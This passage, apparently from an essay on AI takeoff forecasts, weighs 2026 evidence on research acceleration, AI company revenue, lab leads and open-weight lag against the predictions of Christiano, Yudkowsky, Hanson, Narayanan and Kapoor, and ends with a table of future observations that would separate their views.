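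The acceleration surprised even people who expected a fast takeoff. Lifland and colleagues interpret METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, their own model had given this less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. This doesn't necessarily mean a shorter takeoff. When they add an assumed speed-up of 1.2 in May, the model forecasts a slower takeoff, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of its simulations that reach 1.7 by November.

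METR's data are also consistent with a modest jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that the data fit quite well if Anthropic's larger Mythos models brought a sudden gain and progress then ran at 1.63 times the earlier pace. METR rejects a jump as the whole explanation. Even if a jump were the whole explanation, making two years of progress in one year would put Anthropic only about a year ahead of its old trend.

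In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam raises a more serious objection to the fast forecasts. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well AI handles their employees' real tasks. A projection from benchmarks suggested that on 1 September AI could do tasks 26.7 hours long with 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate, which works out at about 12 minutes. Naam also calculates that *AI 2027* overestimated this length more than a hundredfold, and that the gap is growing.

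On these figures, *AI 2027* underestimated the acceleration of research and greatly overestimated progress on everyday tasks. Both could be true, since a company can use AI for the parts of research it does well and leave the rest to people. Naam's comparison also has weaknesses, some of which he discusses. He has little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead, and some workplace requests may be impossible. If a quarter of the requests fail for reasons unrelated to the model, no model can reach 80% overall. Still, his figures are a good reason not to treat a 27-hour benchmark horizon as 27 hours of ordinary work.

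### Speed in the economy

Growth in world output does not yet separate the views. It has stayed at around 3% a year for years, as Yudkowsky, Hanson, and Narayanan and Kapoor would all expect at this stage. Christiano expects growth to accelerate before the most powerful AI arrives, so continued ordinary growth would count more strongly against his view with each large advance in capability.

AI companies' revenue was the first indicator to accelerate. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The acceleration may not last, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose, even without either company growing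 faster.

These figures support Christiano's claim that AI would have large commercial effects before it could do everything. But if growth stayed so far above threefold a year, takeoff would fail his doubling test. Revenue is only a rough substitute for output.

Evidence from software suggests that much of the productivity gain from AI doesn't reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption, but it doesn't show how long the delays will last.

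### Locality

Yudkowsky expects one project to eventually pull away as progress speeds up, while Hanson expects copying and trade to keep the others close. The lead is better measured in months than as a ratio of capabilities, because the ratio grows when everybody speeds up, even if the gap in months stays the same.

No company has taken a clear lead in public results. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, in the same month that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. A nine-point gap on a steep part of the scale may mean very little. In the invented example above, a model would gain that much in only about five weeks.

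The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China and trail the best closed models by several months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on one index at the start of December. The AI Futures Project's mid-2026 figure for China's lag was about seven months. A seven-month lead means a time horizon 2.1 times as long if horizons double every 196 days, or 3.9 times as long if they double every 3.6 months.

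Public comparisons also omit what companies have not released. METR's Anthropic data include two unreleased models that share dates with public ones, and dprkay calculates that the gap in each case equals only about three weeks of progress. That hidden lead is small, but the estimate covers only two models at one company. METR also had restricted access to the models, including, Lorica notes, the unreleased ones.

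The redactions are weak evidence about locality. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks it knows useful things that its rivals don't. Hanson expects such secrets to leak before they matter much. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training an AI that can replace human researchers, and perhaps the finished model. Such a theft would spread the gains to a second country, but not to the whole economy.

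Commercial success is becoming less even. If OpenAI's revenue grew 3.5-fold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, Anthropic's would nearly triple relative to OpenAI's every year. But a company can win customers without having much better AI, and nobody can extrapolate these two trends far. So far the evidence points to a small group of leaders rather than a single dominant project or an even spread. This is compatible with Christiano's view and with the early part of Kokotajlo's.

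### How the forecasts have fared

Christiano's predictions about the years before AGI have been more accurate than Yudkowsky's. He expected AI to bring in large revenues and attract heavy investment before AGI, and skills such as coding to improve fairly smoothly. Yudkowsky won the olympiad bet, which was about a less important question but was a much clearer test.

Yudkowsky can fairly object that this scoring favours whoever made more predictions about the near future. He argued in his 2021 exchange with Christiano that world output tends to return to its trend until an AI can break from it, so ordinary growth so far is not evidence against his view. It is weak evidence for his view at best, since most people who expect no takeoff predicted the same thing.

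AI has been useful and profitable for years while remaining well short of superintelligence. That is much longer than the "weeks or hours" Yudkowsky described in 2008, but it doesn't refute him, because his forecast covers only the period after self-improvement takes hold. It doesn't support him either, since his forecast allows any number of slow years beforehand. Christiano's forecast, by contrast, would have been weakened if AI had remained useless until just before superintelligence.

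The evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view is mixed. Slow gains from faster coding and weak results on open-ended tasks support it, and Kapoor said METR's findings on open-ended tasks did not surprise him. The measured acceleration at Anthropic is hard to reconcile with their statement about self-improvement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) even found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim, that the economy will take decades to change, has barely been tested.

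### Disagreements about a later stage

Several views fit the present evidence equally well because they disagree about something that hasn't happened yet. Bostrom measures takeoff from the point when AI matches people across the board, so the recent acceleration doesn't show how long his takeoff will last. Hanson's and Christiano's predictions differ only once growth is already very fast. Ord and Davidson can accept the same speed-up today and still disagree about whether the time needed to train each new model will eventually limit it.

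| Later observation | Would support | Would count against |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all the research at a leading company for two years, and progress hardly speeds up | People who expect a persistent bottleneck | Kokotajlo |
| AI clearly causes world output to grow by 10% in a year | Christiano | Yudkowsky, Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Output doubles every few months for several years without accelerating further | Hanson | Christiano |
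| One company's lead keeps growing in months while progress speeds up | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
| AI beats experts at nearly all cognitive work for a decade, and growth stays near 3% | Narayanan and Kapoor on adoption | Christiano and Hanson |

The fourth observation may be the earliest to appear, but it is also the easiest for companies to hide. To check it, an outsider would need regular results from several companies' unreleased models on the same tests. The two observations about fast growth in output would be public, though on Yudkowsky's view nobody would be alive to make them.
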